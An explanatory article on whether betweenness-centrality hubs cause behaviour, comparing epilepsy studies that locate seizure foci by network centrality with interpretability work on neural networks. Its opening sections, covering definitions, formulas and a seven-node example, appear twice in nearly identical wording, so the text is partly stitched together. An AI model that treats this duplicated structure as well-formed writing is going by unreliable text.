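# Betweenness-Centrality Hubs as Causes of Behaviour in Epileptic Brain Networks and Artificial Neural Networks

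## What does a centrality score measure, and how does it differ from a causal effect?

Centrality scores rank the nodes of a network by their position in it. One of the best known, betweenness centrality, is the share of the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node. Epilepsy researchers have computed it for sites in the brain to try to find where seizures start. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, rank internal components by similar measures. Both uses raise the question of whether a node that lies on most of the shortest paths through a network is also the one that produces the behaviour.

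A centrality score alone cannot show what a part of a network does. It is computed from a list of nodes and links, without touching the system the list describes, whereas measuring a causal effect requires changing a part and seeing what happens. The two can agree, but they are different quantities.

### Graphs and scores

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. The nodes may be regions or electrode sites in a brain network, and single units or attention heads in an artificial one. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information between token positions. A weighted edge has a number, usually the strength of the link. A directed edge runs from *i* to *j*, whether or not another runs from *j* to *i*. In the formulas, *n* is the number of nodes and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from *i* to *j*, or zero if there is none.

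There is no shortage of ways to score a node. Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, describes more than 400 and counts over forty new ones a year. Applied work mostly uses a few old ones. The simplest is strength, the sum of the weights of a node's edges:

$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$$

If every edge has weight 1, a node's strength equals its degree, the number of edges it has. In a directed graph, strength splits into an incoming and an outgoing total.

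Closeness is the inverse of a node's average distance to all the others, where $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between *i* and *j*:

$$c_i = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}}$$

Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score when its neighbours have high scores:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j$$

This has a solution even though it looks circular. The scores are the entries of the leading eigenvector of the weight matrix, and $\lambda$ is its largest eigenvalue.

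Then there is betweenness, which *Range-limited Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (2011) credits to Anthonisse and to Freeman:

$$b_i = \frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{h<j} \frac{\rho_{hj}(i)}{\rho_{hj}}$$

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes that do not include *i*. For each pair, $\rho_{hj}$ is the number of shortest paths between *h* and *j*, and $\rho_{hj}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through *i*. The factor in front divides by the number of pairs, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Rubinov and Sporns (2010), in *Complex network measures of brain connectivity*, give an equivalent formula in their guide for neuroscientists. White and Borgatti (1994), in *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs*, extended the measure to directed graphs, where a path must follow the direction of the edges.

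Conventions for calculating betweenness differ, which makes papers harder to compare. Newman, in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, counts the end-points of a path as lying on it, which changes the nodes' scores but not their ranking.

A hub is a node near the top of one of these rankings, so the word means little unless the ranking is specified. Freeman formalised three measures and interpreted each one. In Shvydun's summary, degree reflects communication activity, closeness reflects independence from the control of others, and betweenness reflects potential control over the flow of information. The word "control" implies a causal effect, but the betweenness formula contains only counts of paths.

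Closeness and betweenness depend on path lengths, so computing them from edge weights requires converting each weight to a length. A stronger link should count as a shorter one, so the usual conversion is length = 1/weight. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.1 give lengths of 2 and 10. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its edges. Rubinov and Sporns note that these lengths have no units and do not represent distance in space, and they give the inverse only as an example of a conversion. Another decreasing function can produce different shortest paths from the same data, and sometimes a different hub.

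### A seven-node example

In an example network, a seventh node, D, connects two triangles, A-B-C and E-F-G, through one edge to C and one to E. Every edge has weight 1.

The six nodes other than D form 15 pairs. Nine of those pairs have one member in each triangle, and every path between them passes through D, so D has a betweenness of 9/15, or 0.60. A and B must each go through C to reach D, E, F or G, which makes 8 of the 15 pairs that exclude C, so C has a betweenness of 8/15, or 0.53.

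| Node | Degree | Eigenvector (C set to 1) | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C and E | 3 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| A, B, F and G | 2 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0 |

D has as few edges as any node in the graph, but it ranks first on betweenness and closeness. C and E rank first on degree and eigenvector centrality. So "the hub of this network" doesn't identify a node until someone chooses a measure. In a star, where the only edges connect one central node to every other node, all four measures rank the centre first. I suspect many people picture a star when they hear "hub".

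## What does a centrality score measure, and how does it differ from a causal effect?

Centrality scores rank the parts of a network by their position in it. Betweenness centrality, one of the best known, is the share of the shortest routes between other parts of the network that run through a given part. Epilepsy researchers have computed it for sites in the brain to try to find where seizures start. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, rank internal components by similar measures. Both uses raise the question of whether a part that lies on most of the routes through a network also produces the network's behaviour.

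We can't tell what a part of a network does from its centrality score alone. Anyone can compute the score from a list of nodes and links without touching the system the list describes. Finding out what a part does requires changing it and seeing what happens. A part with a high score may also have a large causal effect, but the two are different quantities, so it helps to define both before looking at brains.

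### Graphs and scores

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs. In a brain network, the nodes may be regions or electrode sites. In an artificial network, they may be single units or attention heads, which are the components of a transformer that move information between token positions. A weighted edge has a number, usually the strength of the link. A directed edge runs from *i* to *j*, and there may or may not be another from *j* to *i*. In the formulas, *n* is the number of nodes and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from *i* to *j*, or zero if there is none.

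There is no shortage of ways to score a node. Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, describes more than 400 and counts over forty new ones a year. Applied work mostly uses a few old ones. The simplest is strength, the sum of the weights of a node's edges:

$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$$

If every edge has weight 1, a node's strength equals its degree, the number of edges attached to it. In a directed graph, strength splits into an incoming and an outgoing total.

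Closeness is the inverse of a node's average distance to all the others, where $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between *i* and *j*:

$$c_i = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}}$$

Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score when its neighbours have high scores:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j$$

This apparently circular definition has a solution in which the scores are the entries of the leading eigenvector of the weight matrix and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue.

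Then there is betweenness, which *Range-limited Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (2011) credits to Anthonisse and to Freeman:

$$b_i = \frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{h<j} \frac{\rho_{hj}(i)}{\rho_{hj}}$$

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes that do not include *i*. For each pair, $\rho_{hj}$ is the number of shortest paths between *h* and *j*, and $\rho_{hj}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through *i*. The factor in front of the sum divides by the number of pairs, so the score lies between 0 and 1. *Complex network measures of brain connectivity* (Rubinov and Sporns, 2010), a guide for neuroscientists, gives an equivalent formula. *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs* (White and Borgatti, 1994) extends the score to graphs whose edges have a direction that paths must follow.

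Papers use different conventions for calculating betweenness, which makes their scores harder to compare. In *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, Newman counts the end-points of a path as lying on it, which changes the scores but not the ranking of nodes.

A hub is a node near the top of one of these rankings, so the term means little unless the ranking is specified. Freeman formalised three measures and gave each an interpretation. In Shvydun's summary, degree reflects communication activity, closeness reflects independence from the control of others, and betweenness reflects potential control over the flow of information. "Control" is a causal word, but the betweenness formula contains only counts of paths.

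Closeness and betweenness are calculated from path lengths, so edge weights must first be converted to lengths. A stronger link should have a shorter length, so the usual conversion is length = 1/weight. A weight of 0.5 gives a length of 2, and a weight of 0.1 gives a length of 10. A path's length is the sum of its edge lengths. Rubinov and Sporns point out that these lengths typically have no units and do not represent distance in space. They give 1/weight only as an example. Another decreasing function can produce different shortest paths from the same data, and sometimes a different hub.

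### A seven-node example

An example network consists of two triangles, A-B-C and E-F-G, and a seventh node, D, with one edge to C and one to E. Every edge has weight 1.

The six nodes other than D form 15 pairs. Nine of those pairs have one member in each triangle, and every path between them goes through D, so D has a betweenness of 9/15, or 0.60. A and B must each go through C to reach D, E, F or G. That accounts for 8 of the 15 pairs that exclude C, so C has a betweenness of 8/15, or 0.53.

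| Node | Degree | Eigenvector (C set to 1) | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C and E | 3 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| A, B, F and G | 2 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0 |

D has as few edges as any node in the graph. It comes first on betweenness and closeness, while C and E come first on degree and eigenvector centrality. So "the hub of this network" picks out nothing until someone chooses a measure. (In a star, where one centre has an edge to every other node and there are no other edges, all four measures put the centre first. The word "hub" probably owes some of its appeal to that picture.)

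Adding a direct edge between C and E can change D's betweenness, depending on the edge's weight. The path from C to E through D has length 2. If the new edge has weight 0.4, its length is 2.5, so all nine crossings still run through D and its betweenness stays at 0.60. If the new edge has weight 0.6, its length is 1.67, so all nine crossings switch to it and D's betweenness falls to 0. Raising the weight of this one edge from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore moves D from the top of the ranking to the bottom, even though D's own edges are unchanged and its strength remains 2.

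This is a practical worry in brain data, where the weights are noisy estimates. Researchers also often delete edges below a threshold before computing anything. Rubinov and Sporns observe that this threshold is often arbitrary and recommend repeating the analysis across a broad range of thresholds.

*Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (Bi, Jiao and Zhou, 2025) compared how 16 centrality measures rank the nodes of 80 real networks, using Kendall's tau. This statistic is the share of node pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The average across all pairs of measures was about 0.55, which, ignoring ties, means that two measures put roughly 78% of node pairs in the same order. Degree belonged to one tight cluster of measures, and closeness and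 eigenvector centrality to another. Betweenness belonged to neither cluster and was one of five measures that correlated only weakly with the rest.

So betweenness carries information that degree does not, but that information may not be about influence. Results from Bi and colleagues give reason for caution. They simulated an epidemic on each network and scored the measures on two tasks, finding the single nodes from which the infection spread furthest and finding the best set of nodes to start from. Measures that did well on one task tended to do badly on the other (the two rankings had a tau of −0.42). They suggest this is because some measures pick top nodes that sit close together, so the areas they infect overlap. Even with the network and the process fixed, the best measure changed with the outcome of interest.

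A centrality formula can look sensible and still rank nodes implausibly. Chebotarev and Gubanov (2020), in *How to choose the most appropriate centrality measure?*, discuss a published score that adds up the degrees of all other nodes, discounted by distance. The score satisfies four of the six formal requirements in the paper that proposed it, one more than betweenness does, but it ranks the centre of a star network below the leaves.

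### What betweenness assumes about traffic

The betweenness formula assumes that every pair of nodes exchanges the same amount of whatever moves through the network, and that all of it takes a shortest path.

Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, examined how centrality measures perform when traffic moves through a network in different ways. He sorted flows by route, from shortest paths only to walks that may revisit nodes and edges freely, and by method of spread. For example, a parcel is only ever in one place, while people who pass on gossip keep it and may tell one friend at a time or a whole room. In his simulations, the standard formulas worked fully only for flows that matched their assumptions, and gave what he calls the "wrong" answer for others. He adds that the most commonly used measures do not suit most of the flows researchers care about.

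Brains and artificial neural networks do not seem to route signals along the shortest path to a destination. A neuron's spike travels down many branches of its axon at once, and a unit in an artificial network sends its output along all of its outgoing weights.

Other versions of betweenness relax the assumption that traffic follows only shortest paths. Freeman, Borgatti and White (1991), in *Centrality in valued graphs*, treated the network as a system of flows that can use several independent paths at once. Newman instead used a random walk, which moves from node to node at random until it reaches its target, and counted the net number of times the walk passes through each node. He proved that this count equals the electrical current through the node when every edge is an identical resistor.

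Suppose the seven-node graph again has a direct edge between C and E, this time with weight 1. The shortest-path betweenness of D is then 0. But a current crossing from one triangle to the other divides between the direct edge and the detour through D, which has twice the resistance, so D carries a third of it. Nine of the 15 pairs of other nodes lie in different triangles, so D has a random-walk betweenness of 0.20, with end-points excluded. Newman uses a larger graph of the same shape to argue that the shortest-path version can overlook nodes that plausibly matter. He advises computing both measures. If they roughly agree, either will do, and if they differ a lot, one has to find out how information actually moves before drawing conclusions about any node.

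### Position, removal and responsibility

A causal effect is the change in an outcome when someone sets, alters or removes a node while the rest of the system runs on. In the notation of causal theory, the effect on an outcome *Y* of moving node *i* from value *x* to value *x′* is

$$E[Y \mid do(X_i = x')] - E[Y \mid do(X_i = x)]$$

where *do* marks a value that an experimenter imposes, as opposed to one that the experimenter happens to observe. Ablation is the version in which the experimenter takes away a component's contribution. In an artificial network this means overwriting the component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measuring what changes. In a brain it means surgery, which is a good deal less precise.

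Even if altering a component has a large effect on a behaviour, the component may have no special role in that behaviour. Cutting the power to a building stops the lift, but we wouldn't say the mains cable controls the lift. A component is a causal locus if altering it changes one particular behaviour far more than altering comparable components does, and far more than it changes other behaviours.

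These notions can apply to different nodes even in the original seven-node graph. Suppose that a signal travels from A to F and produces a twitch, while another travels from B to G and produces a blink. Removing D stops both, along with anything else that depends on traffic between the triangles, so D has a large removal effect, but it is not a causal locus of the twitch. Removing A stops the twitch but not the blink. A is therefore a much better candidate for the locus, as is F, even though A's betweenness is 0. If the behaviour of interest is instead a rhythm that A, B and C maintain among themselves, removing D may have no effect, despite its betweenness of 0.60.

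The claims "D is central", "removing D changes something" and "D is responsible for the twitch" therefore need different evidence. A graph is enough to show that D is central. Showing that removing D changes something requires an intervention on D. Showing that D is responsible for the twitch also requires interventions on other nodes and measurements of other behaviours. It is easy to move from one claim to the next without collecting the extra evidence.

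Some centrality measures do imitate removal. Shvydun groups them as vitality measures, which take the difference between a property of the whole network with and without the node. If the property is the number of pairs of nodes with some path between them, deleting D from the original graph lowers the count of 21 by 15, deleting C lowers it by 14, and deleting A lowers it by 6. This calculation uses only the graph, so A scores far below D whichever behaviour is being studied. When the property is instead the outcome of a simulation, the score is a causal effect inside the simulation. How well it matches the effect in the real system depends on how good the simulation is.

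### Graphs of connections and graphs of correlations

Researchers have to choose what counts as an edge in a brain network. Rubinov and Sporns distinguish anatomical connections, typically white matter tracts, from functional connections, which are correlations over time between the activities of two regions and can link regions with no tract between them. The edges of a functional network are statistical dependencies of this second kind. For example, in *On the Centrality of the Focus in Human Epileptic Brain Networks*, Geier, Kuhnert and colleagues (2013) drew an edge between every pair of electrode sites, regardless of anatomy, and weighted it by how closely the two signals stayed in phase.

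Researchers face the same choice with artificial networks. They can take the edges from the trained weights, so that the graph is the same for every input, or from recorded activity, which gives a functional network that can change with the inputs.

The choice of graph matters a great deal for betweenness because a path means something different in each kind. In an anatomical network, a path is a possible route for a signal. In a functional network, according to Rubinov and Sporns, it is a sequence of statistical associations, which may not correspond to any flow of information along anatomical connections.

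Suppose that in a simple linear chain of three nodes, C drives D and D drives E, with no other links, and neighbours correlate at 0.8. C and E then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the functional network has an edge between them even though no physical link joins them. If the length of each edge is the reciprocal of its correlation, the route through D has length 1/0.8 + 1/0.8 = 2.5, while the direct edge has length 1/0.64 = 1.56. The shortest path from C to E therefore skips D, and D has a betweenness of 0 in the functional network even though it relays everything that reaches E from C.

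This is an extreme case of a problem that Rubinov and Sporns warn about. Anatomically central nodes create functional links between regions that have no direct connection, and those links make the central nodes less prominent in the functional network. Psychologists have run into a related difficulty with networks whose nodes are variables such as symptoms and whose edges are statistical associations. *What Do Centrality Measures Measure in Psychological Networks?* concludes that betweenness and closeness seem especially unsuitable as measures of a node's importance in these networks, and one of its suggestions is to drop the notion of node centrality altogether.

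Edge directions estimated from recordings alone do not establish that one region influences another. Nelson and Bonner (2020) note in *Neuronal graphs* that ordinary correlation is insensitive to causality, so graphs based on it usually have no directions, but that measures such as transfer entropy can supply them. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one signal helps to predict another. It is more informative than correlation, but a third region that drives both signals at different delays can also produce transfer entropy between them. Rubinov and Sporns reserve the term "effective connections" for causal influences of one region on another, and mention observed perturbations as a way of estimating them.

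### The focus and the epileptogenic zone

Epilepsy surgery has its own terms for some of these distinctions. When medication fails, clinicians may plan an operation using intracranial EEG, which records from electrodes on or inside the brain. The seizure onset zone, also called the epileptic focus, is the area where these recordings show seizures beginning. It is an observation that depends on where the electrodes are. If a seizure starts in a spot that no electrode covers, the first electrode to detect it only marks a place the seizure reached early as it spread.

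The epileptogenic zone is the tissue whose removal is necessary and sufficient to stop seizures. This definition is causal, and only the outcome of surgery can confirm the zone's location. A study that finds high betweenness at the seizure focus has compared a node's position in the graph with the place where seizures were observed to start, but has not yet tested anything about the epileptogenic zone.

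A successful operation can show that removing certain tissue was enough to stop seizures, but not that all of it had to be removed. Geier and colleagues studied a patient whose seizures arose deep in the left temporal lobe. The patient became completely seizure-free after a selective amygdalohippocampectomy, which removes the amygdala and part of the hippocampus. A smaller operation might also have worked, but that can no longer be tested in this patient.

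## Is the epileptic focus the most central node in the brain network?

The epileptic focus is sometimes the most central node, but not reliably. Several teams have found that the focus, or the tissue that surgeons removed, ranks near the top for centrality in a patient's functional network, but they used different centrality measures. In a study of 82 seizures, sites next to the focus had the highest betweenness more often than the focus did.

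A focal seizure starts in a limited area and then draws in others. Li, Chennuri and colleagues (2018), in *Using network analysis to localize the epileptogenic zone from invasive EEG recordings*, suggest that the epileptogenic zone becomes highly central when a seizure occurs because it recruits many other regions. If so, neurologists should be able to identify the zone from its connections even when they can't pick it out in the raw traces. This would be useful because, according to Li and colleagues, surgery succeeds in barely 60–65% of cases, and they attribute many of the failures to poor localisation.

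Hubs also look like good targets for treatment. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Network Connectivity Analysis to Identify Epileptogenic Zones Based on Stereo-Electroencephalography*, write that removing nodes with high betweenness will significantly change a network's performance. This is a causal prediction, but they compute betweenness from recordings alone.

The argument from spread works better for some measures than for others. In his doctoral thesis on node importance, *Knotenwichtigkeiten in räumlich ausgedehnten dynamischen Systemen*, Geier (2018) expects the seizure onset zone to rank high on strength, closeness and eigenvector centrality. He doesn't necessarily expect it to rank high on betweenness, since activity that starts at a site doesn't have to pass through it. He thinks high betweenness is more likely in the neighbouring tissue, which relays the activity to the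 rest of the brain. In the seven-node graph, for example, A started the twitch but had a betweenness of 0. There was therefore reason to doubt from the outset that betweenness would find the focus.

### The evidence for betweenness

Wilke, Worrell and He (2011), in *Graph analysis of epileptogenic networks in human partial epilepsy*, nevertheless found a match between the focus and the most central node in intracranial EEG from 25 patients at the Mayo Clinic. Their earlier paper, *Connectivity analysis of ictal activity from electrocorticography* (2009), explained why a network method is appealing for seizures that begin in the neocortex. These seizures often spread so fast that doctors struggle to see where they began, which makes the patients poor candidates for surgery.

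According to the review *Identification of the Epileptogenic Zone from Stereo-EEG Signals*, the team estimated directed links with the directed transfer function. This method fits a model that predicts each electrode's signal from the recent past of all the electrodes, then uses the model to calculate how much of the activity at one site, at a given frequency, traces back to another. The links have directions and weights, but because they are based on prediction, an unrecorded region can create false ones, as it can with transfer entropy.

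In patients who became seizure-free, betweenness correlated with the location of the tissue surgeons had removed. The review *Mapping Epileptic Activity* reports that the electrodes with the highest betweenness overlapped significantly with both the resected area and the seizure onset zone that neurologists had marked by eye. The analysis also found high-betweenness sites that the clinicians had not identified. These could be parts of the epileptic network or false alarms.

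The match was most closely associated with good surgical outcomes in the gamma band, which covers fast oscillations above roughly 30 Hz. It also appeared between seizures, both during brief epileptic spikes and in randomly chosen periods. This would be useful if it held up, because patients can spend days or weeks with electrodes in their skulls waiting for a spontaneous seizure, at risk of infection and bleeding.

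A match between high-betweenness sites and resected tissue partly shows that betweenness agrees with clinicians, because surgeons chose that tissue largely on the basis of where clinicians believed seizures started. Freedom from seizures after surgery also does not show which part of the removed tissue mattered. To find out whether the high-betweenness sites did, researchers would have to compare patients whose hubs were removed with patients whose hubs were not.

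Betweenness is also hard to interpret in this kind of network, because the directed transfer function doesn't separate direct influence from influence that travels through other sites. A relay can therefore have low betweenness, just as it can in a network of correlations.

Mao and colleagues provide some independent support. They recorded from seven patients in Shanghai with stereo-EEG, which uses thin electrodes that reach deep into the brain, and averaged each site's scores from 10 seconds before seizure onset to 5 seconds after. Sites that scored more than half the maximum on betweenness closely matched the clinicians' epileptogenic zone in all seven patients, as did sites with a high in-degree (incoming strength). Out-degree (outgoing strength) showed no significant differences. The sample is small, and the criterion for a good outcome was loose, since surgery only had to cut seizure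 frequency by at least half. Four of the seven patients had a complete reduction.

### Other measures that find the focus

Many of the papers that call the focus a hub use a measure other than betweenness. In *Epileptogenic networks of type II focal cortical dysplasia*, Varotto and colleagues (2012) studied ten patients whose epileptogenic zone was unusually easy to define because it coincided with a malformed patch of cortex. They found a distinctive pattern of connections there, mainly in the gamma band, before, during and between seizures. They concluded that the malformed tissue acted as the hub of the epileptic network, while other regions involved in the seizures served as "secondary" generators. But *Mapping Epileptic Activity* explains that they identified the hub by its out-degree. Using the first 20 seconds of seizure activity, Van Mierlo and colleagues also found the highest out-degree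 inside the resected area in eight patients who had successful surgery.

Li and colleagues ranked electrodes by eigenvector centrality at each moment from a minute before a seizure to a minute after it. Their sample was larger, with 113 seizures from 42 patients at four centres, and included patients whose operations had failed. Electrodes in the epileptogenic zone tended to have low centrality before the seizure, high centrality during it and lower centrality again afterwards. They then used an algorithm to search for electrodes with this pattern, without giving it the surgical outcomes.

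The algorithm's choice of epileptogenic zone matched the clinicians' more often in the 26 patients with successful outcomes than in the 16 with failed ones. This is better evidence than a match in successful cases alone, because a method that merely copied the clinicians should match them just as often when they were wrong. However, the failures included patients whose epileptogenic zone nobody could locate, so the difference may arise because seizures that are hard for clinicians to locate are also hard for any algorithm. The definition of success was also broad enough to include patients who still needed medication to manage their epilepsy.

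These results provide little information about betweenness. In Geier's recordings, strength and eigenvector centrality had a rank correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 when he estimated links from ordinary correlation or phase synchrony. The correlation between strength and betweenness was only 0.17 to 0.39, depending on the method. An electrode that rises sharply in the eigenvector ranking during a seizure has probably become strongly linked to many others, but it may not lie on the shortest paths between them. Li and colleagues also found that the focus had low centrality before seizures, so someone who ranked the same electrodes a minute too early could miss it.

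Adkinson, Karumuri and colleagues (2019), in *Connectivity and Centrality Characteristics of the Epileptogenic Focus Using Directed Network Analysis*, analysed the onset of 92 seizures in nine patients with temporal lobe epilepsy, keeping only links stronger than those in randomised versions of the data. In the gamma band, sites in the focus had greater inward centrality than other sites, the opposite direction from what Varotto and colleagues found. Some inward measures located the focus in all nine patients, which is impressive, but the team computed many measures and the claim applies only to particular ones.

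In *Graph theoretical analysis of evoked potentials*, Hays, Coogan and colleagues (2021) measured links by electrical stimulation instead of estimating them from spontaneous activity. In 18 patients, they sent 50 brief pulses through each pair of neighbouring electrodes and measured the responses elsewhere. A link's weight was the size of the response in the first 10 to 50 milliseconds, relative to the background. They calculated several measures of each site's outward links, including out-degree and a "hub" score designed for ranking web pages. A site has a high hub score if it projects strongly to sites that receive strong projections from other hubs.

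They concentrated on the mesial temporal region, which includes the hippocampus and amygdala. When seizures began only there, electrodes in the region had greater outward centrality than electrodes in healthy tissue elsewhere. These electrodes also had greater outward centrality than mesial temporal electrodes in patients whose seizures began elsewhere or in several places at once. Only four patients had a single mesial temporal focus, so the comparison uses many electrodes from few patients.

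### The evidence against

The clearest negative result for betweenness also comes from electrical stimulation. In *Evoked directional network characteristics of epileptogenic tissue*, van Blooijs, Leijten and colleagues (2018) studied 21 patients in Utrecht, with a median of 64 stimulated electrodes per patient. They applied ten pulses to each pair of neighbouring electrodes and drew an edge from both to every electrode that responded within 100 milliseconds. An edge therefore means that a pulse at one place produced a response at another, which is much closer to a causal link than a correlation is.

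In-degree and out-degree were higher in the resected area and the seizure onset zone than elsewhere. The difference was greater in the 15 patients who became seizure-free. In the other six, the resected area had a lower in-degree than the surrounding tissue, which might mean surgeons removed the wrong part. Betweenness did not differ in any of these comparisons.

This may be because epileptogenic tissue had dense connections within itself and received little input from outside. A site in a close-knit, fairly isolated cluster can have many links even if few routes between other sites pass through it. In the seven-node graph, for example, A and B have as many edges as D but zero betweenness.

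One negative result doesn't settle the question. The team recorded only whether a response occurred, so a weak link counted as much as a strong one. They also stimulated between seizures, but the match that Wilke and colleagues reported appeared between seizures too, so the brain's state alone can't explain the disagreement.

Geier, Bialonski and colleagues (2015), in *How important is the seizure onset zone for seizure dynamics?*, asked which region ranks highest during seizures. They used 82 seizures from 52 patients in Bonn, who had an average of 66 electrode contacts. Because the electrodes were arranged differently in every patient, they sorted the contacts into three groups: the focus, its neighbourhood (contacts within two positions of the focus) and the rest. In a talk, *Data Science meets Neuroscience*, Dickten and Geier (2015) summarised the result by saying that the neighbourhood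 is important for generating seizures and the focus "plays secondary role". They also raised the possibility of removing the neighbourhood instead of the focus.

In his thesis, Geier divided each recording into 2.5-second windows, built a network for each window and scored each group by the upper quartile of its contacts' centralities. When he used the original recordings and based links on correlation or phase synchrony, the neighbourhood had the highest betweenness score in about 50% of seizures, the focus in 40–45% and the remote contacts in 5–10%. On strength, closeness and eigenvector centrality, the neighbourhood scored highest in more than 40% of seizures and the focus in only 20–30%, about the same as the remote contacts.

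The focus held about 18% of the contacts, the neighbourhood 20% and the remote group 62%. If location made no difference and scores varied independently, the focus and the neighbourhood would each come first in roughly 36% of seizures and the remote group in roughly 29%, because smaller groups have more erratic quartiles. The betweenness result is barely above chance for the focus and moderately above it for the neighbourhood. The remote contacts stand out most, because they come first so rarely. High betweenness therefore does seem to indicate the right part of the brain, but not the focus in particular.

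The order also changed during the seizure. Just before onset, the neighbourhood ranked first on betweenness in 60% of recordings and the focus in about 30%. By the last fifth of the seizure, the focus ranked first in 45% and the neighbourhood in 40%. Geier suggests that the neighbourhood may be a bridge that lets a seizure spread without playing an active part in starting or stopping it. The rankings also fit another reading of his data, in which the neighbourhood's strong links put it in an ideal position to help start a seizure. He acknowledges that the two readings partly contradict each other.

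### How the method can change the answer

Some of the disagreement about direction may come from arithmetic. Mao and colleagues and Adkinson and colleagues, who both found high inward scores, used versions of partial directed coherence. This is built from the same kind of predictive model as the directed transfer function but is meant to isolate direct links. If $A_{ij}(f)$ is the model's term for the influence of site *j* on site *i* at frequency *f*, the version that Mao and colleagues used is

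$$\text{PDC}_{ij}(f) = \frac{|A_{ij}(f)|^2}{\sum_k |A_{kj}(f)|^2}$$

The denominator is the sum of everything that leaves *j*, including what *j* sends to itself, so every site has a total outflow of 1. Mao and colleagues then divided each site's total by the number of sites. In a network of 100 sites, no out-degree could therefore exceed 0.01, while an in-degree could in principle approach 0.99. This difference makes it unsurprising that in-degree separated the sites and out-degree did not.

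The directed transfer function normally has the reverse constraint, because it divides by the total inflow to the receiving site. This leaves out-degree free to vary, and van Mierlo and colleagues found the highest out-degree in the focus when they used an adaptive version of this method. The pattern isn't perfect, since Varotto and colleagues found a high out-degree with partial directed coherence. Comparisons of hub direction across these papers should still account for each measure's denominator.

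The review *Current Conceptual Understanding of the Epileptogenic Network From Stereoelectroencephalography-Based Connectivity Inferences* proposes a biological explanation. It suggests that other regions suppress the focus between seizures, which gives the focus strong inward links, and that this suppression may fail when a seizure starts, so outward links dominate. However, Adkinson and colleagues found strong inward links at seizure onset, which does not fit this explanation well.

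The reference electrode causes a different problem. An EEG signal is always a voltage between two points, and in a standard recording all the contacts share one reference. Any activity at the reference then appears in every channel and makes them look synchronised. This can distort the ranking badly. Geier, Elger and Lehnertz (2012), in *How Important Is the Focus in Epileptic Brain Networks?*, averaged centralities over the seizure-free parts of recordings that lasted several days. Degree put the focus on top in 9 of 15 patients. With betweenness and closeness, sites near the reference electrodes came out as important in 14 of 15. (The methods section of the same abstract mentions only 13 patients.)

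Researchers have two common ways to reduce this problem. One is a bipolar montage, which replaces the original signals with the differences between neighbouring contacts. Anything the two contacts share cancels out, including real brain activity that reaches both at once. The other is to choose a measure of synchrony that ignores simultaneous signals. If $\Delta\phi(t)$ is the difference in phase between two signals at time *t*, and there are *T* time points, two of the measures in Geier's thesis are

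$$R = \left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_t e^{i\Delta\phi(t)}\right| \qquad P = \left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \operatorname{sign}\big(\sin \Delta\phi(t)\big)\right|$$

The mean phase coherence, *R*, is high whenever the phase difference between two signals stays constant, even at zero. The phase lag index, *P*, is high only when one signal consistently leads the other. A shared reference adds the same signal to both channels with no delay, so it tends to raise *R* but should have much less effect on *P*.

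Geier and Lehnertz (2017) examined how link estimators and montages affect the rankings, and the thesis includes the main results. It uses the same 82 seizures throughout, yet the winner changes:

| How Geier built the network | Focus first | Neighbourhood first | Remote first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation or *R*, shared reference | 40–45% | about 50% | 5–10% |
| Correlation or *R*, bipolar | 50–55% | 30–45% | about 10% |
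| *P*, shared reference | 40–55% | 25–37% | 12–22% |
| *P*, bipolar | about 50% | 30–40% | 5–10% |

The top two rows are for betweenness, and the bottom two give the range across all four centrality measures. With a bipolar montage or the phase lag index, the focus usually ranks above its neighbourhood, possibly because these methods remove false links. But the bipolar montage slightly biases the comparison towards the focus, because Geier assigned a pair of contacts to the focus if either contact belonged to it.

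The agreement is much worse for individual nodes. Geier compared *R* on bipolar data with *P* on data with a shared reference. Both combinations are meant to deal with the same problem, so their results should be similar. For betweenness, the top node was the same in 1% of cases, the same or a direct neighbour in 18%, and in the same group in 46%. For strength, the figures were 15%, 30% and 58%, which are probably still too low for a surgeon to rely on. Even when Geier kept *P* and changed only the montage, the top node on betweenness matched in 4% of cases, about what chance would produce. He found no convincing explanation, and he could not tell which combination was right because the true network is unknown.

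Differences in frequency may explain some of the conflict between the Bonn and Mayo Clinic results. Geier filtered the signals to 1–45 Hz, which removes most of the gamma band, where Wilke and colleagues found their closest match. But gamma may not always be the best band to use. *A network-based EEG source imaging framework for noninvasive localization of epileptogenic zones* (2026) used scalp recordings from before seizures and found that delta-band (1–4 Hz) out-degree matched the resected area in 7 of 15 patients. In the patient whose results it shows in detail, the match was less apparent in gamma, perhaps partly because scalp electrodes pick up fast activity poorly.

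Having many bands and measures to choose from also makes it easier to find a combination that works in a small group of patients. *Locating the epileptogenic zone for drug-resistant epilepsy through neuroelectrophysiological brain network topology* (2026) combines betweenness and three other measures with seven frequency bands, which gives 28 features per node. With so many candidates, it is very important to test the best-performing features on new patients.

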